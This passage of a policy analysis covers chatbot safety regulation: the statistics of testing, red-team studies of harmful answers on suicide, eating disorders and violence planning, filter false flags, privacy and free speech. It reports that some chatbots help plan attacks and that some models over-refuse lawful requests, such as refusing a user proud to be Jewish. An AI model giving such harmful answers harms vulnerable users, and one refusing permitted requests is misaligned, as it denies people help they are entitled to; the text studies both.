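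The two approaches are compatible, and the UK has already started to combine them. The harder disagreement is about redress. Parallel Parliament records Kidron telling peers that the government's regulations would not extend to "enforcement or to redress" and would leave parents with nowhere to go. She was wrong about enforcement, because the regulations can give Ofcom its usual powers to investigate and fine, but she was right that section 216A creates no claim for a family. Her amendments would have let someone at risk of serious harm from a chatbot ask a court to order changes to it, and the final Act contains no equivalent right.

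## Can regulators test a model, and what would strict duties cost?

Several of the new duties depend on testing. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial tests of the most capable models, and a supplier accused under the UK's nudification offence would need evidence that its safeguards work. A regulator can test a chatbot, but the tests only estimate how often it fails. A law that tolerates very few failures gives companies reason to refuse more lawful requests and examine more private conversations.

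### What can 3,000 tests show?

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so one safe answer to a prompt does not guarantee the next will be safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers let it choose words partly at random and collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the best of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, so the percentages may not apply to those larger models.

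A regulator therefore has to estimate a rate. Suppose testers hold n independent conversations with a chatbot that fails in each with probability p. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for large n gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a chatbot passes all 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate, p, is about 1 in 1,000. If it has a million similar conversations a day, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 1,000 failures a day. To rule out an average of more than one failure a day, testers would need about three million conversations without a failure. If the chatbot fails once in 3,000 tests, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 630.

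The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real conversations. Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 tests but covers only 30 situations. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures with less testing. Angell and colleagues built a deliberately unsafe version of each model, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test prompt was to cause a failure and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. Their misuse forecasts, based on 900 prompts, came within a factor of ten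 of the worst risk among 90,000 prompts 86% of the time. Forecasts this rough can warn a developer but cannot prove that a company has exceeded a legal limit. The unsafe-version method also requires access to the model's internals, which a regulator would have to obtain from the company.

By the time a regulator finishes testing a model, the company may have replaced it. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. The models had been released within about four months of each other. On questions that clinicians had rated high risk, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. A direct answer is not always dangerous, but a regulator that had approved GPT-5 would have known little about how GPT-5.1 would respond to the same questions.

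### Do test prompts resemble real use?

Testers write prompts to find failures, so they usually ask for dangerous things more often and more bluntly than ordinary users. Ordinary users may hint at a problem or return to it after several weeks. Many testers, like CCDH, use a developer interface instead of the app.

Stamatis and colleagues compared test results with real use. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. They ran 30 of CCDH's prompts 100 times each. Ash gave harmful answers to 8.4% of the prompts about eating disorders, compared with 54% for general-purpose models. They then examined 20,000 real conversations between Ash and users who had agreed to take part. In three conversations (0.015%), a user mentioned self-harm and Ash did not offer crisis resources.

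This does not show that tests exaggerate the danger several hundredfold. The real users had a separate filter that displayed a crisis banner, while the researchers tested the model without it. One exercise also counted harmful answers, while the other counted missing referrals. Clinicians read only the conversations that another AI model had flagged and the filter had missed, so the count of three is a minimum. The company was also assessing its own product.

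Better data can make tests more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave anonymised patterns from real conversations to Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, which used them to make its simulated users more lifelike. The two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their developer interfaces differ from their apps. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test of delusional conversations from transcripts real people had supplied. All this depended on voluntary cooperation, which a regulator cannot count on from the companies with the worst results.

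### What independent tests have found

Tests conducted since CCDH's 2025 study, which used invented 13-year-olds, suggest that leading chatbots now handle obvious danger better. In August 2026, Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. The newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been clear. Some replies urged the user to seek help and also supplied the harmful material.

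The companies did not dispute these findings in their statements to Axios. OpenAI said the report showed "encouraging progress" and that the company had more work to do. Google said Gemini continued to improve, and Anthropic said such reports helped it see where its safeguards worked and where they could improve.

Chatbots can also fail by leaving something out. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service. A filter for harmful text would not detect these omissions, and a duty limited to illegal content would not cover them. California's rule on crisis referrals addresses the problem more directly.

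All the chatbots that the company Mpathic tested with role plays did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The role plays included clues that users had presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. The 15-year-old who asks a fitness chatbot for a 500-calorie diet is giving this kind of clue. Common Sense Media (2025), which advises families on technology, similarly found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved on explicit content about suicide but missed warning signs of other conditions.

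Companies' chatbots can differ widely in how often they help users plan violence. In late 2025, CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour, so the exact ranking may not be reliable, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Meta AI and Claude. The gap also suggests that the companies whose chatbots did worse could have done better with existing methods.

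Someone still has to decide which answers count as failures, and experts do not always agree. *DistressBench* asked clinicians to label individual replies in longer conversations, but the labels were too unreliable to use. It found that models scored lower on conversations with several turns (68.5%) than on those with a single turn (74.2%), but could not explain why. A regulator would have the same difficulty proving which reply in a long conversation was at fault.

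Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped develop an audit that tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Ofcom could draw on that expertise instead of building its own from scratch.

### Judging precautions instead of single answers

If one bad answer were enough to break the law, no company could offer a chatbot without legal risk. Even with a failure rate of one in a million conversations, a company whose chatbot handled a million conversations a day would break the law about once a day. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that "there are always going to be failures" and that developers should try to anticipate them.

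The best reply is that a regulator can judge a company's systems and processes, as most duties of care already allow. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* takes this approach. It would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and to publish "Digital Safety Plans" explaining how they have met their duties.

Some processes, such as the handling of user reports, are easier to test than a model. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's EU form. OpenAI left 19 of the 20 reports unanswered. The sample is small, but the true rate of non-response to such reports was very probably above 75%.

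A company can have excellent written procedures and still have a dangerous model, so regulators also need to test what the model does. They could require a company to set a target failure rate, publish its results and explain how it responded when it missed the target. Tests can show how much a precaution reduces failures, but it takes a value judgment to decide how many failures the public should accept in return for a useful service.

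### How many flags would be false?

Many of the duties that carry over to chatbots rely on filters, and even an accurate filter can produce mostly false flags when illegal content is rare. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges, of which 1 in 100,000, or 10,000, are illegal. A filter that catches 95% of them flags 9,500 correctly and misses 500. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,990,000 lawful exchanges, it produces 999,990 false flags, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct.

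If staff spent 30 seconds on each false flag, checking them all would take more than 8,300 hours. A second automated check can remove most false flags before staff see them. Ash, for example, uses a fast program to flag any possible mention of suicide or self-harm and a slower language model to verify each flag. The table assumes a second check that confirms 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

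| Result for a billion exchanges | One filter | Filter and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal exchanges caught | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Illegal exchanges missed | 500 | 975 |
| Lawful exchanges wrongly flagged | 999,990 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 47% |

With one filter, the service wrongly blocks about 105 lawful exchanges for each illegal one it stops. Blocking everything the filter flags makes sense only to someone who thinks missing an illegal exchange is at least about 105 times as bad as blocking a lawful one. The second check lowers that ratio to about 1.1, so people with quite different values could accept the result. But it also misses 475 more illegal exchanges, which might be unacceptable for child abuse images.

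The ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. A user whose harmless question is blocked can rephrase it, but a false report to the police could do lasting damage. Regulators could reasonably let a filter with many false flags withhold answers, but require much stronger evidence before a company suspends or reports anyone.

### Lawful requests that models refuse

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) objects that Bill C-34's duties are so broad that companies will be tempted to "over-comply" at the expense of expression and privacy. A company has reason to make its model refuse if it faces a large fine for a dangerous answer and none for an unnecessary refusal.

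A safer model may not have to refuse more harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest refusal rate for harmless prompts but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

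This weakens the claim that safety always requires more refusals, although a company that tightened the filter on one model might still have to accept more of them. The models are also older and mostly smaller than today's leading chatbots. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard over-refusal tests were "close to saturated" on six more recent models, so those tests no longer reveal much about the best systems.

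The remaining mistakes may affect some people more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to a user who simply wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused lawful questions about criminal law more often when the prompt mentioned a legal setting. A court clerk who explains why they need the information could therefore get less help than someone who gives no reason.

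Ash also shows the drawback of caution. It directly answered none of the high-risk questions about suicide, but it also directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions, while all three OpenAI models answered every one. A mental health app may have good reasons to respond to a low-risk question with support instead of facts, but a student or journalist using a general-purpose chatbot would probably find that frustrating.

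A regulator can reduce the incentive to refuse by measuring mistaken refusals as well as harmful answers. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology prompts, includes a separate set of 15 requests that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. A safety test could also include lawful questions about contraception, eating disorders or drug safety that a model should answer. People would still disagree about which questions to include for a 13-year-old.

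### Scanning private conversations

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bans any general obligation to monitor content or look actively for signs of illegal activity. The rule is older than the Act. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court could not make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated files. In 2019, it allowed courts to order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one already ruled illegal, provided Facebook did not have to assess each post independently.

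Checking only the model's answers might not avoid the ban, because whether an answer is harmful often depends on the question. "Yes, that should work" is harmless in a conversation about a cake recipe but dangerous in one about an overdose. The filter therefore has to check the user's words too, and a court might regard a duty to do this in every conversation as general monitoring.

Automatically checking for single dangerous answers probably adds little intrusion, because the software processes every message anyway. Detecting harm that builds up over time can be more intrusive. To notice that a teenager has become dependent on a chatbot, a company may have to store and analyse months of intimate conversations. Design rules, such as a ban on chatbots expressing distress when a child wants to leave, can reduce the risk of dependence without anyone reading the child's messages.

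Privacy objections are also prominent in Canada. JCCF (2026), a legal campaign group, argues that Bill C-34 unjustifiably limits privacy and free expression. It also criticises the bill for imposing unspecified monitoring and crisis-intervention duties on chatbots. The Department of Justice Canada says that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. The bill would answer part of JCCF's objection if it specified, for example, when software may examine a conversation and when a person may read it.

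A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shows the harm that privacy protections might allow. According to CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids, OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT for possible links to violence, and the company had banned the account. A ban does not warn anyone outside the company, but a rule requiring companies to report every such flag would send the police many innocent people's conversations, for the reasons given in the filter example. Better data on how often flagged users go on to commit violence would help set a threshold for reporting, but it would not settle how much privacy people should give up to prevent a rare attack.

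### Free expression in Europe and the United States

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information as well as to share it. A government can restrict this right if the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1976 that this protection covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". A duty that stops a model from answering an adult's lawful question can therefore interfere with the adult's right to receive information, even if the model has no rights of its own.

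European law leaves room for duties on chatbots, particularly to protect children, but vague duties are open to challenge. Critics of Australia's bill called it an "Orwellian" system of censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. That seems exaggerated for a law that requires reasonable precautions against listed harms, though criticism of its looser definitions would be fairer.

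The First Amendment to the US Constitution is stricter. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography made without real children, although obscene images remain illegal. In 2011, it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. But in 2025, it allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. Age checks for sexual chatbots therefore look legally safer than a broad ban on lawful answers that might upset a child.

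The reply that regulators can judge systems and processes is also weaker in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about speech and encouraged them to censor it. A very similar assessment is central to the UK and Australian laws.

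American lawmakers may do better with rules that govern conduct or require factual disclosures, such as a notice that the user is talking to an AI. They can also argue that a chatbot's output is not protected speech, a question that the Florida judge in the *Garcia* case did not finally decide. Courts are more likely to accept a restriction if good studies show that a particular feature harms children. With weaker evidence, a European court might accept a rule that an American court would reject, because it gives more weight to protecting children and less to speech.

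### The burden on small developers

A small company needs as many tests as a large one to establish a given failure rate. A start-up with 1,000 conversations a day needs 3,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, just as OpenAI does, and must repeat them whenever it changes the model. Computing costs may be manageable, since three million tests at one US cent each would cost $30,000. Hiring clinicians to write realistic conversations and lawyers to document the results could be much harder for a small company to afford.

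One answer is to base the number of required tests on the expected number of failures. If a service has N conversations a day and the regulator will tolerate F failures a day, the service needs about 3N/F tests without a failure. With a limit of ten failures a day, a service with a million conversations needs 300,000 tests and one with 10,000 needs 3,000. This is fair in terms of total harm, but it gives each user of a small service less protection, and a parent whose child uses a small companion app could reasonably object.

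Sharing the testing work would reduce this trade-off. Transluce plans to publish its testing tools by the end of 2026, and a supplier could test its model once for all the businesses that license it. Each business would then need to test only its own instructions, filters and age checks. After Character.AI barred teenagers, smaller developers tried to attract them, which is a reason not to exempt small companies completely.
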